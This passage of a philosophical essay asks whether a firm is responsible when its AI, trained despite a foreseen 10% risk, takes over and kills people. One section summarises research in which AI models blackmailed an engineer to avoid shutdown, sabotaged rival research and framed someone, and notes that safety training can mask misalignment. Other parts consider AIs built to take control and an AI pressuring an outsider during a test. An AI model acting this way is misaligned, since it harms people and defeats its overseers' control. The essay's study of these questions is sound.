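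One can condemn the developers and still defend having children. One reply to Benatar is that people also do a great deal of good, but he doubts that the good is enough to make up for the harm to other people, animals and the environment. He also thinks that saving two lives wouldn't outweigh one violent murder, and he refuses to count benefits to future generations, because those generations wouldn't exist if people followed the duty not to have children. A critic could answer that most people never come close to killing anyone, and that if everyone followed the duty humanity would die out, which many of us consider a much greater loss than Benatar does.

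The firm can't use most of this defence. Humanity wouldn't die out if the firm declined to train its AI. Benatar grants that a particular child might do enough good to justify creating it, but he doubts that parents could know this beforehand. The firm's staff did look into what their particular AI might do, and they estimated a 10% chance that it would kill everyone.

The firm is better placed than parents in one respect, because it can at least count the benefits to existing patients. Many of the patients its AI might cure are already alive and would exist whether or not anyone built the AI, so Benatar's reason for ignoring future generations doesn't apply to them.

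Benatar's argument concerns the decision to create and does not cover whether a creator also does what the creatures do. The breeders act wrongly before any of their animals bites anyone. If the firm is like them, it acts wrongly by training the AI, even in the nine cases out of ten where no takeover follows. This conclusion does not depend on whether the firm would count as killing the victims in the tenth case.

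### "God only allowed it"

The free will defence addresses whether God, who made everyone and knew what they might do, is responsible for the murders people commit. Alvin Plantinga, who gave its best-known modern version, argued that a world containing free people may be more valuable than a world without them, and that even an all-powerful God can't make people free and also make them always choose well. On this view God only allows the evil that the murderer does.

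J. L. Mackie had already raised the main objection in 1955. He argued that if someone can freely choose well once, there is no contradiction in someone freely choosing well every time, and he asked why God didn't create only people who would always choose well. Plantinga replied that free people's choices aren't up to God alone. It may be that everyone God could have created would have done wrong at least once, whatever circumstances God put them in. Mackie found it strange that an omnipotent being would be limited by such facts before creating anybody.

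Plantinga's reply works better for the firm than for God, because it isn't strange for developers to face facts they can't change. The managers can say that nobody knows how to build an AI this capable that will never choose to kill. But like the carmaker who can't make working brakes, they still need an excuse for going ahead. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about God and procreation. The value of freedom might explain why God lets people do evil once they exist, but whether it justifies creating them is a separate question.

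The firm also lacks the good that is supposed to make God's risk worthwhile. In the free will defence, freedom to do wrong is part of what gives doing right its value. The firm wanted cures, and a cure is just as valuable if it comes from an AI that couldn't have chosen genocide. Believers can add that the victims owe God their existence and that God can make it up to them after death, but the firm can't claim either about the people its AI kills.

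According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who say that God only allowed a murder mean that God made it possible but not certain. As the poisoner with uncertain doses showed, that isn't the difference between doing and allowing. A manager who says "we only allowed it" may likewise mean only that the deaths were never certain, which is true but doesn't show that the firm merely allowed them.

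In a plainer sense, God might allow a murder by watching it happen and not stepping in. The firm does something similar when it sees the warning signs and leaves the AI on, but by then it has already done much more, including making the AI.

### Makers who plan the crime

Compatibilists believe that people can be free and responsible even if determinism is true and the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Their opponents have tried to refute them with stories about makers. In Alfred Mele's zygote argument, a goddess called Diana assembles a fertilised egg in a deterministic universe. She knows enough to be sure that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who in thirty years will think carefully and then do what she wants. Suppose that he commits a murder. Ernie is sane and self-controlled, and nobody interferes with him after his conception. If Diana's planning means that he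 isn't responsible, it is hard to see why someone whose character comes from blind natural causes should be.

Derk Pereboom argues for a similar conclusion with four cases, which Buckareff (2025) sets out in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*. In all of them, Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists press a button just before he deliberates, which makes him reason selfishly enough to decide on murder. In the second, they created him and programmed him to reason selfishly much of the time, but they don't intervene afterwards. In the third, his home and community trained him to reason that way, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary man in a deterministic world. Pereboom thinks Plum isn't responsible when the neuroscientists press the button. He finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum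 responsible, so he concludes that the ordinary man isn't responsible either.

The firm's AI is most like the Plum whom the neuroscientists programmed, and somewhat like the one whose community trained him. If Pereboom is right and the AI's training settled what it would do, the AI isn't responsible for the killings. It wouldn't matter that the firm never wanted them, since Pereboom says that Plum would be equally blameless if he had been manipulated by a machine that came into existence by chance.

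Pereboom's argument would apply to the managers as well as the AI. If determinism is true, the managers' genes and upbringing settled their decision to train the AI just as firmly as the training settled what the AI did. Anyone who uses the argument to excuse the AI, leaving only the managers to blame, needs to explain why it doesn't excuse them too.

Compatibilists can either insist that Plum is responsible in all four cases or look for a difference between the manipulated Plum and the ordinary one. Buckareff takes the second approach, and the difference he finds is the button. He compares the manipulated Plum to a man in an example from Christopher Peacocke. A neurophysiologist reads the man's intentions and chooses to produce the nerve impulses that carry them out. The man's body moves as he intended, but whether it moves is entirely up to the neurophysiologist, so the movement isn't the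 man's own action. Similarly, Buckareff argues, the neuroscientists are guiding Plum's decision towards the result they want, so deciding to kill White isn't something that Plum intentionally does. A brain implant that simply did the work of damaged tissue would be different, because it would help Plum to make up his own mind.

This argument is about direct interference, and Buckareff doesn't extend it to the programmed Plum or to Ernie. He mentions other philosophers who have argued that someone like Ernie also differs from an ordinary person, because Ernie is carrying out his maker's plan.

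Neither reply makes the AI's killings the firm's own acts. In the months before the takeover, nobody was steering the AI's deliberations, and nobody had planned a massacre for it to carry out. If the AI is an agent at all, its decision to kill was more its own than Ernie's decision was his.

That doesn't clear the firm, because these stories are about whether the *manipulated* person is responsible, and hardly anyone doubts that Diana is. We can make her case more like the firm's by removing her bad intentions. Suppose she makes Ernie because he will discover a cure when he is twenty-five, and she regrets that he will also murder somebody when he is thirty. She is still seriously to blame. Now suppose she foresees only a 10% chance of the murder. She is less to blame, but she has still risked the victim's life, and her responsibility for that depends very little on whether Ernie has free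 will.

### A nut and a pill

Ordinary people may judge such chains differently from philosophers. In *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, Murray and Lombrozo (2017) ran seven online experiments, each with 480 participants in the United States. In one of the six stories they used, Cedric is having breakfast opposite a businessman. A tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops something into a cup of coffee at their table, the businessman jumps up, and the table knocks Cedric over backwards and kills him.

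Murray and Lombrozo varied what the tourist and the businessman knew and wanted, and sometimes replaced them with a pigeon and a dog. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that each of the two was morally responsible for the death, brought it about freely, deserved blame and caused it. The researchers averaged these ratings into one score.

In every version below, the businessman jumps up in order to kill Cedric. The versions use the Manhattan story as an illustration, but each score covers all six stories and comes from about 120 people.

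| What sets the businessman off | Score for the tourist or pigeon | Score for the businessman |
|---|---|---|
| A pigeon accidentally drops a nut | 2.60 | 5.74 |
| The tourist drops a nut to fluster him and doesn't foresee a death | 4.95 | 5.47 |
| The tourist drops a nut to fluster him and foresees the death without intending it | 5.13 | 5.44 |
| The tourist drops a nut to make him kill Cedric | 6.11 | 4.87 |
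| The same version, in another experiment | 5.90 | 5.42 |
| The tourist drops a pill that makes him want to kill | 6.50 | 3.63 |

The tourist who foresees the death without intending it is most like the firm. Participants held him almost as responsible as the businessman who meant to kill, and rated both well above the scale's midpoint of 4. They weren't dividing up a fixed amount of responsibility.

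They did give the managers' defence a little weight. The same tourist scored 5.13 when the businessman wanted Cedric dead, and 5.74 when the businessman, like the tourist, merely foresaw the death and jumped up only to avoid a scalding. So a second person's intention to kill reduced the tourist's score by only about 0.6 points.

Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Two experiments included the version in which the tourist uses a nut to bring about the killing, and the businessman scored 4.87 in one and 5.42 in the other. That gap is about as large as the effect that Murray and Lombrozo attribute to the tourist intending the death rather than just foreseeing it. Oddly, the tourist scored nearly as high when he had no idea that anyone would die as when he foresaw it, though this comparison is also between separate experiments. The effect of the pill is much larger, and the businessman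 had a similar score, 3.52, in an earlier experiment with the pill version.

The pill mattered, in their view, because it bypassed the businessman's normal reasoning and wishes. Training also gives an AI goals without persuading it of anything, but there was no earlier, gentler AI whose wishes the firm overrode, as the pill overrode the businessman's. After training, the AI acts on its own goals and reasoning, so people might judge it more like the businessman with the nut. However, none of the stories was about someone who had made the person who killed. The tourist in the closest version also knew that the death was coming, whereas the firm's staff thought it unlikely.

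### How much of an AI's character do developers choose?

Diana chose everything about Ernie, while parents choose rather little about their children. Research from 2026 suggests that AI developers fall between the two, and that they often can't tell how much about their systems they chose.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tried to correct a fault in its AI, Claude. In fictional tests, some Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged a rival's research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did things like this in 22% of trials. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%.

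Training on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice worked at least as well. The AI in these examples never had to resist temptation itself, but the trained model's misbehaviour still fell almost to zero, with about one twenty-eighth as much text as the researchers had needed when they used imitations of the test. In other experiments, they trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

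This looks like authorship, because developers wrote down the character they wanted and the AI came to behave more like it in situations the training had never covered. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) similarly found that two models given identical final training could end up with different values if they had first been given different documents about how a model should behave.

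The same research also gives good evidence that the control is weak. Kutasov and colleagues think that nobody at Anthropic had trained Claude to blackmail people, even by accident. Its safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, and when it had to act on its own, it seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from its initial training text, probably including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Small details of the remedy also had large effects. When the researchers left out one step, in which Claude rewrote the model answers to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate rose from about 1% to 19%. They admit that they don't fully understand why some of their methods work.

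In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied unwanted traits in the company's Gemini model, including blackmail in the same kind of test. Developers had tried removing bad examples from the training data, but this often didn't work. The blackmail came largely from the older model that had written the training examples. For some small sets of prompts, having another model write the answers removed the trait, but deleting the prompts did not. The researchers still don't know which features of the data pass the behaviour on.

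Anthropic's researchers were no more confident by December, when Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This needn't contradict the results from May, which came from smaller and older models. Some methods failed to generalize in those experiments too. For example, training on imitations of the test lowered the score on that test but didn't improve the results of separate audits. Some kinds of training generalize much more widely than others, and developers often have to try them to find out which. Checking the result is also getting harder because, as Lindsey notes, the newest models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

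### Less of an author, more of a gambler

If the firm's control over its AI was as weak as the more worrying findings suggest, the managers could argue that the AI's murderous goal wasn't really their work. They had tried to give it a good character, they could say, but it developed a bad one, as a child might despite its parents' efforts.

Whether the developers made the agent matters for whether the firm *did* the harm. Woollard hesitates to say that someone has done or allowed a harm that came about wholly through another's independent will. The more closely developers can design what an AI wants, the less independent of them its will is, and the more natural it is to say that they killed people through it. An AI whose goals surprised everyone who worked on it has a better claim to a will of its own, though perhaps not a strong one. The AI didn't choose its goals any more than the developers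 did, and a goal that arises by accident in training still results from something the firm was doing.

Weak control also counts against the firm, because its staff knew their control was weak. Suppose one dog breeder spends years selecting for aggression and produces a dog that will reliably attack strangers. Another crosses breeds almost at random, has no idea how the puppies will turn out, and lets them run loose in a playground. If a dog from each kills a child, only the first breeder designed a killer. The second is less the author of his dog's temper because he didn't choose it, but his ignorance made it more reckless to let the dog loose.

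Developers can avoid blame whether their control over an AI's character is strong or weak. If they can shape its character reliably, they can give it a decent one, and if they can't, they can wait to build a potentially lethal AI until they can. Blaming them in both cases is therefore less unfair than it may seem.

A careful firm whose AI turns out to be dangerous may have an excuse, depending on how good its evidence of safety was. Suppose a firm trains its AI on thousands of imitations of its own safety test, watches the rate of misbehaviour fall to zero, and concludes that the AI is safe. Before anyone had studied such training, that conclusion might have been an honest mistake. Kutasov and colleagues have since warned that the training can hide misalignment without removing much of it, and Anthropic had used some training of this kind on two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude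 Haiku 4.5. A firm that now relied on a perfect score obtained this way would have made its AI look safer than the firm had reason to think it was.

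## Are the deaths intended or only foreseen?

Nobody at the firm wanted anyone to die. So far this has mattered mostly to how much the staff are to blame, but many philosophers and Catholic theologians think that intentions can also affect what people may do. According to the doctrine of double effect, we may sometimes cause a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as an end or as a means to something good. The managers could say that they were trying to cure diseases and that the deaths were a very unlikely side effect.

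### From self-defence to four conditions

Philosophers usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, who asked in the thirteenth century whether we may kill an attacker. Augustine had thought not, because private self-defence always involves too much self-love. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains, Aquinas replied that one act can have two effects, only one of which the agent intends. A man can intend to save his own life without intending to kill his attacker, so he may strike even if the attacker dies, as long as he uses no more force than he needs.

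Scholars disagree about what Aquinas meant. In *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949), Mangan defended the usual reading against Vicente Alonso, who thought Aquinas would have let the defender choose the attacker's death as a means, though not as an end in itself. Weiss (2017) argues that Aquinas was stricter about innocent people and thought it wrong to foreseeably cause their deaths. If Weiss is right, the firm can hardly appeal to Aquinas, since the people its AI kills haven't attacked anyone.

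According to Mangan, the first person to apply the principle explicitly to killing the innocent seems to have been Cardinal Cajetan, in the early sixteenth century. His example was a judge who privately knows that a defendant is innocent but has to condemn him on the evidence in court. In 1647 Domingo de Santa Teresa, one of a group of theologians known as the Salmanticenses, set out to discuss when one may permit illicit sexual pleasure, and ended up with rules that covered every kind of act with a bad side effect. Mangan lists four conditions for the modern principle, which must all hold at once:

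1. The act itself is good or at least indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The agent has a proportionately serious reason for permitting the bad effect.

The standard illustration is a pair of bomber pilots. The terror bomber kills civilians so that their government will lose heart and surrender. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, knowing that the explosion will kill just as many civilians nearby. Many people think that only the tactical bomber may go ahead.

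The philosopher of action Michael Bratman described how the difference would affect the pilots' planning. Suppose each pilot thinks of a troop movement that would help his side, then realises it would also prompt the enemy to evacuate the civilians. The terror bomber has to drop the idea because it would ruin his plan, while the tactical bomber can go ahead with it and, if he is decent, will be relieved.

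Careful defenders of the doctrine hold that even an unintended harm needs a good enough reason. A doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine may intend only to relieve the pain, but that is nowhere near a good enough reason for the patient's death. The tactical bomber is also responsible for the civilians he kills and needs a good enough reason for their deaths. So a firm that meets Mangan's first three conditions isn't permitted to go ahead unless it also has a good enough reason for the deaths it foresees.

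### Trying the conditions on the firm

In *The Principle of Double Effect*, Murphy (2013) says that writers on double effect tend to hurry past the first condition. He argues that it concerns types of act. A bare physical movement, such as bending a finger, is neither right nor wrong. We can judge an act only once we know what type of act the agent is trying to perform, and some types, such as raping or trafficking people, may be wrong whatever good comes of them. We can't identify these types from the principle of double effect itself, so we need other arguments for that.

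Training a computer program isn't a wrong type of act. The other conditions assess its possible results, and these include exposing eight billion people to a 10% chance of death without asking them, even though that sounds like a wrong type of act in itself. A rule that it is always wrong to gamble with strangers' lives seems too strong, since anyone who builds a power station or drives to work exposes strangers to some risk that they never agreed to. The firm would be more likely to fail the first condition if it had lied to a regulator about the 10% risk to get permission for the training.

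Whether the firm meets the second condition depends on what it intended. Its plan clearly would not have failed if nobody had died, and if somebody had invented a way for people to survive a takeover, the managers would have welcomed it. Their intentions were no worse when they left the AI running months later. They may have wanted to protect their revenue or to avoid believing the warning signs, but nobody's death would have helped them do either.

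The firm meets the third condition more easily than the tactical bomber does. His bombs destroy the target and kill the civilians in the same explosion, whereas the firm's good and bad effects largely exclude each other. If an AI kills everyone, nobody is left to cure, so the deaths could hardly be a means to the cures.

Suzanne Uniacke, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks that the distinction between intending and foreseeing also applies to gambles in which only one of the two effects is likely to happen, though it may seem odd to call this a double effect. Her example is a parent who throws a child out of a burning building, intending to save the child but foreseeing that the fall may be fatal.

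The encyclopedia replies that the parent doesn't intend the child's death but does intend to put the child at risk, because the rescue works by exchanging a certain death for a likely survival. The same is true of a surgeon who attempts a dangerous operation on a dying patient. The firm might say something similar about people who are dying of a disease that its AI could cure. But most of the people it endangers are not dying, and putting them at risk does nothing to cure anyone else, so the risk to them is a by-product of the training, as their deaths would be.

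So the firm seems to meet the first three conditions, or at least the second and third, and its defence depends on whether it had a good enough reason to take the risk.

### Developers with other aims

Not everyone who works on AI thinks that the end of humanity would be a disaster. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, from January 2024, reported that Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AIs by reward), had said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He told the magazine that biological extinction was not the point, because our understanding and intelligence could go on without human bodies. Larry Page, a cofounder of Google, had reportedly dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "sentimental nonsense". According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier has said that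 few people think we should make way for AI, but that those who do hold very influential positions.

In September 2025, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI or AI-enhanced people is inevitable. He argued that nobody governs the whole world, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence operates and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power over time. He thought we should be proud of this, but he granted that it could go badly and agreed that any change should be voluntary. He has since become a developer, as a cofounder of Oak Lab, which aims to build AIs that keep learning from experience. Asked in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* whether humans would become irrelevant if the company succeeded, he replied, "I don't think that's true at all."

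None of this shows that Sutton intends anybody's death. People can expect something to happen, and even look forward to it, without doing anything in order to bring it about. An employee may be sure that her awful boss will be fired, and buy champagne to celebrate, without having had any part in the firing.

Suppose instead that the head of the firm trains the AI because she hopes it will wipe people out and take their place. If governments started building shelters where people could survive a takeover, she would see the shelters as an obstacle and look for a way round them. By Bratman's test, she intends the deaths, so she fails Mangan's second condition. She fails it even if she sincerely believes that the universe would be better off with AIs than with us. The terror bomber may also believe that his bombing is for the best, and the doctrine would be useless if a strong enough belief of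 this kind exempted people from it.

A gentler enthusiast might hope that people will choose to have fewer children and leave the world to AIs over several centuries. If his AI kills everyone next year, he gets the succession he wanted, but he never intended the killing. He is much like the managers in the running case, although we might worry that he would try less hard to prevent a takeover.

Another developer likes people but doesn't trust them to run things. He thinks an AI could end war and disease, but only if nobody could overrule it, so he designs one to take control and keep it. He needs people to lose control, just as the terror bomber needs civilians to die. If losing all say in how the world runs is a harm, he is using a harm as a means, and he fails the third condition even if his AI never physically hurts anyone. If the AI also kills people who resist, he may have foreseen those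 deaths without intending them, and he would then have to justify them separately.

This developer may deny that he intends even the loss of control. He might say that his plan will work as long as nobody interferes with the AI, and that people could keep every power they now have if they were willing to leave it alone.

### How close is close enough?

Jonathan Bennett made a similar point about the terror bomber, which McMahan (1994) explains in *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect*. The bomber needs the civilians only to appear dead until their government surrenders. His plan would have worked equally well if they had been hiding in deep shelters and came out unharmed after the war. So if people intend only what their plans strictly require, the terror bomber doesn't intend to kill anyone either, and the doctrine loses its best example.

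This is known as the problem of closeness. Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, quote another case from Philippa Foot. A fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, the water is rising, and the explorers trapped behind him have a stick of dynamite. Foot thinks it would be ridiculous for them to say that they wanted only to blow him into small pieces, and that his death was a side effect. In *Plans and their Accomplishment*, a magnate tells you to sneak into a zoo at night and kill the first mammal you see, which turns out to be the zookeeper. You could hardly defend yourself by saying that you intended to kill a mammal and not a human being.

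The natural response is that some harms are so close to what a person strictly intends that we should treat them as intended too. But we then have to say how close they must be. Stuchlik (2021) calls this extremely difficult, even while defending the doctrine in the chapter *The Closeness Problem*.

Another reply, from *Terror, Targeting and Double Effect*, is that the terror bomber had to make the civilians look dead somehow. He could in theory have used holograms or mind-altering drugs, but he chose to kill them, so killing them was his means.

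McMahan thinks such replies prove too much. Suppose your only defence against a murderous attacker is a flamethrower. Many followers of Aquinas would say that you can use it intending only to disable him, even though you know he will die. But if the bomber makes people look dead by killing them, then you also seem to disable the attacker by killing him. A recent survey, *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?*, compares several versions of the closeness problem and argues that the strongest remains unsolved.

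The reply about holograms seems right for the developer who wants an AI that nobody can overrule. He needs people not to interfere. He could try to persuade them, but he chooses to make interference impossible, so taking away their control is his means of preventing it.

The managers in the running case didn't intend the deaths, no matter how we solve the problem of closeness. Their plan didn't require people to die, to look dead or to lose control of anything.

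### The public as test subjects

Warren Quinn hoped to avoid relying on closeness by distinguishing direct from indirect agency. Harmful agency is direct when the agent deliberately involves the victims in something because their involvement serves the agent's purpose, and they are harmed at least partly as a result. All other harmful agency is indirect. The terror bomber's agency is direct because he wants the civilians to be caught in the explosion, whether or not he strictly wants them dead. The tactical bomber's agency is indirect because he has no use for the civilians. Quinn thought that direct agency needs a stronger justification than equally harmful indirect agency, because it involves what he called an offensive presumption that the victim is available for one's purposes.

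Critics often complain that AI companies use the public as test subjects, and Quinn's distinction can help us decide when this is literally true. Suppose the firm lifts its AI's restraints to find out how the AI treats people who don't know they are part of an experiment. The firm records what happens and uses it to improve the next model. If the AI manipulates some of these people into killing themselves, the firm's agency is direct because the firm needed them to be exposed to the AI, even though it never wanted anyone to get hurt.

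Now suppose the firm lifts the restraints only so that the AI can do medical research more quickly. Everyone is still in danger, but the firm gains nothing from their being at risk and would prefer them to be out of the AI's reach. The people at risk are like those who live next to a chemical plant. The firm's agency towards them is indirect, and this example is closer to the running case.

A real firm could do both at once by selling its AI and studying how it affects customers. A single test can also affect people it isn't studying. When the UK AI Security Institute ran its security puzzle in July 2026, it was studying the AI models, but one of them tried to pressure an outsider who wasn't supposed to be involved.

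It isn't clear that Quinn's distinction works, however. In a case of McMahan's, you ask your wealthy uncle to run out into the rain and roll up your car windows, though you know there is a one-in-a-million chance that lightning will hit him. It does, and he dies. You involved him for your own purposes and he died as a result, but you did nothing seriously wrong. Quinn could reply that direct agency makes an act worse only if the act would violate somebody's rights anyway, and that your request violated nobody's rights. This reply wouldn't excuse a firm that experiments on the public with a dangerous AI, because people plausibly have a right not to be exposed to a 10% chance of death so that someone can collect data.

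Fischer and colleagues describe a case that the appeal to rights doesn't solve. Jack is in the library and wants to ask Mary for a date, but he would feel awkward if Sam were there. He makes up a story about music at a coffeehouse to get Sam to leave, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack violated Sam's right not to be deceived, and Sam died because Jack used him, but Jack shouldn't be classed with the terror bomber.

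Quinn could require the harm to come from the very thing that made the victim useful. This would let Jack off, because he benefited from Sam being out of the library, and that isn't what killed Sam. But it would also let off the terror bomber, who benefited from the civilians looking dead, which isn't what killed them. Fischer and colleagues conclude that Quinn still has to say how close the useful thing must be to the harm, which was the problem he wanted to avoid.

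A firm could easily be in Jack's position. Suppose it secretly studies how people talk to its AI, and the AI later kills everyone with a virus that it would have made even without the study. The test subjects all die, but not because of the test, and people who had never heard of the AI die in the same way.

Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, considers reading Quinn as objecting to involving people in your projects without giving them a chance to consent. She thinks this can't be right, because it would also forbid benefiting people as a means without their consent. We could avoid that by limiting the principle to harm and serious risk. But the people next door to the chemical plant could then object as strongly as the test subjects, because they had no chance to consent either. The firm in the running case would face the same objection, even though it didn't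 use anyone.

### Should the pilot look inward?

Some philosophers think the doctrine of double effect is wrong to make an act's permissibility depend on the agent's intentions. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who has orders to bomb a town containing a munitions factory and a children's hospital, and who asks us whether he may. Thomson thought it would be very strange to tell him that he may drop the bombs if he would be aiming to destroy the factory, but not if he would be aiming to kill the children, since the same bombs would fall on the same buildings either way. On her view, he needs to think about the war and the children, and examining his own intentions won't help him decide.

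T. M. Scanlon agrees. He thinks we use moral principles both to decide what to do and to criticise how someone decided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concludes that an intention to harm can show what is wrong with a person's reasoning but doesn't make an otherwise permissible act impermissible. Scanlon can still condemn terror bombing, because he thinks destroying a military target can sometimes justify civilian deaths but frightening a population can't, whatever the pilot intends.

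If they are right, the difference between the managers and the woman who hopes AI will replace us is smaller than it seemed. Suppose the managers run one firm and the woman runs another, and both firms are about to train identical AIs with the same 10% risk and the same chance of finding cures. On their view, it is permissible either for both firms to go ahead or for neither. We would think much worse of the woman, but only because of her character.

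A regulator would want to know about her hopes, because she has no reason to keep the restraints working and strong reason to ignore the warning signs. But this makes her project more dangerous than the managers', and Thomson and Scanlon can agree that a more dangerous project is harder to justify.

McMahan offers a better reply by changing the story of the uncle. This time you want your inheritance, so you send him out to close the windows in the hope that lightning will strike him, and it does. The risk is still one in a million and he still does the same thing, but McMahan thinks your intention entirely transforms the morality of what you did. Thomson could say that it was all right to ask him to close the windows and that what repels us is your character. That reply isn't absurd when the risk is so small.

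However, people can choose their plans as well as their bodily movements. If you asked a friend whether you may send your uncle into a storm in the hope that it kills him, the friend could sensibly say no, but that you may send him out to protect the car seats. An adviser can likewise tell the pilot that he may bomb in order to destroy the factory but not in order to kill the children. The pilot doesn't have to examine his intentions to follow this advice, because he hasn't decided on his plan yet. This matters more for an AI project than for a single flight, because training and releasing an AI takes thousands of decisions, and the person in charge will make them differently depending on what the project is for.

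The objection is still partly right, as Reibetanz illustrates with a surgeon who could save five patients by taking the organs of a sixth. He decides against it, but only because a senior colleague would disapprove and he wants a promotion. His motives are selfish, but he is right to leave the sixth patient alone. Reibetanz concludes that if the doctrine condemns acts because of the attitudes behind them, it can't account for people who do the right thing for the wrong reason. Similarly, cancelling the training would be right even if the firm's managers did it only because they were worried about the share price.

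The managers in the running case gain very little from this dispute. Even if intentions affect what people may do, the managers need more than good intentions to justify the training, and if intentions don't affect it, their good ones can't count in favour of the training at all.

### The chairman who didn't care

Ordinary people may not distinguish intended effects from foreseen ones the way philosophers would like. In 2003 the philosopher Joshua Knobe published an experiment on 78 people in a Manhattan park. Half read about a vice-president who tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. The other half read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

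Knobe found that 82% of those who read about the harm said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally. In both stories, the chairman foresaw the effect and didn't care about it.

The result is awkward for double effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, we may call a harm intentional partly because we already disapprove of it. If so, its being intentional can't explain why it was wrong. Outrage at the gamble may make someone feel sure that the firm killed people intentionally. Bratman's test is more reliable, because we can ask what the managers would have done about the shelters without first deciding whether we disapprove of the gamble. A defender of the doctrine can also point out that doing something intentionally is not quite the same as aiming at it. Most of Knobe's participants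 probably didn't think the chairman was *trying* to damage the environment.

If the head of an AI firm heard that the next model would make a fortune and kill a great many people, and replied that she didn't care, most people would probably say that she had killed them intentionally. Unlike the chairman, who knew that the harm would happen, the managers in the running case thought it was unlikely, and they cared about it. Caring seems to make a difference. In a later study by Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian, a city planner approved a toxic waste clean-up that he knew would put people out of work, and he felt terrible about it. Most participants denied that he had increased unemployment intentionally.

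This suggests that the public would be kinder to an AI executive who often spoke about the danger than to one who laughed it off. It might not be much kinder, because someone who says a product has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and then builds it, may find it hard to convince people that she cares.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

Criminal lawyers need more categories than "intended" and "foreseen". The Model Penal Code, which American legal scholars drew up in 1962 and many states have partly adopted, distinguishes four grades of fault. These grades apply to deaths roughly as follows.

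| Grade | What it takes | A developer who fits |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Consciously aiming to cause death | The woman who hopes that her AI will wipe people out |
| Knowledge | Being practically certain of causing death | A developer who releases an AI after concluding that it will kill people |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death | The firm in the running case, if its risk was unjustifiable |
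| Negligence | Failing to notice such a risk when one should have | A firm that never seriously asked whether its AI was dangerous |

A person can kill purposely without thinking that death is likely. If her AI killed people, the woman who hopes for replacement would have killed them purposely, even if she had thought it had only a 10% chance of succeeding, just as a bad shot who aims at his enemy and happens to hit him is a murderer. For people without that aim, the odds matter a great deal, because killing knowingly requires practical certainty that someone will die. The managers didn't have that certainty when they trained the AI, so they didn't kill knowingly. The ones who later left it running might be closer to knowledge, depending on how they interpreted the warning signs.

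The doctrine of double effect draws its main line between purpose and lesser mental states such as knowledge, while the code treats both purposeful and knowing killing as murder. In a standard example, a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance on its cargo. He would be glad if the passengers survived, but he knows that they won't. Few people would want the law to treat him more leniently than a man who blew up the plane to kill his wife. The tactical bomber also kills knowingly, but the law protects him because he has a justification.

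Under the code, reckless killing is usually manslaughter, but it is murder if the recklessness shows extreme indifference to the value of human life. Courts have reached similar results without the code. In 1946, Pennsylvania's highest court upheld the murder conviction of a seventeen-year-old who had put one bullet in a revolver, held it against a friend's side and pulled the trigger three times. He said he hadn't expected it to go off, and the two boys had been on good terms. The chance that he would kill his friend was much higher than one in ten, but only one life was at stake.

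German law has no separate grade of recklessness, so it treats people who knowingly take a risk as acting either with intent or with negligence. Someone who sees that death is possible and comes to terms with it has a form of intent, whereas someone who seriously trusts that no one will die is only negligent. In 2020, Germany's highest criminal court upheld the murder conviction of a man who had raced another driver through central Berlin at night, gone through a red light and killed a 69-year-old in another car. The managers could say they trusted that no one would die, and point out that they were risking their own lives too, which German courts treat as some evidence of such trust. But the prosecution could produce the firm's own estimate of a one-in-ten chance that people would die, which is hard to reconcile with seriously trusting that they wouldn't.

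The estimate also hurts the firm under the American code, because a firm that had never made one might be only negligent. The code may therefore give developers some reason not to investigate, but a developer who suspects that an AI could be lethal and avoids finding out is already aware of a risk and may be reckless in ignoring it. The managers knew about the risk and it was certainly substantial, so their best argument under the code is that it was not "unjustifiable". They would have to show that the cures were worth the risk.

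## Can the expected benefits justify imposing the risk?

The 10% risk in the running case is in the same range as estimates from some of the people who build AI, and most of those people are still building it.

### What developers say the risk is

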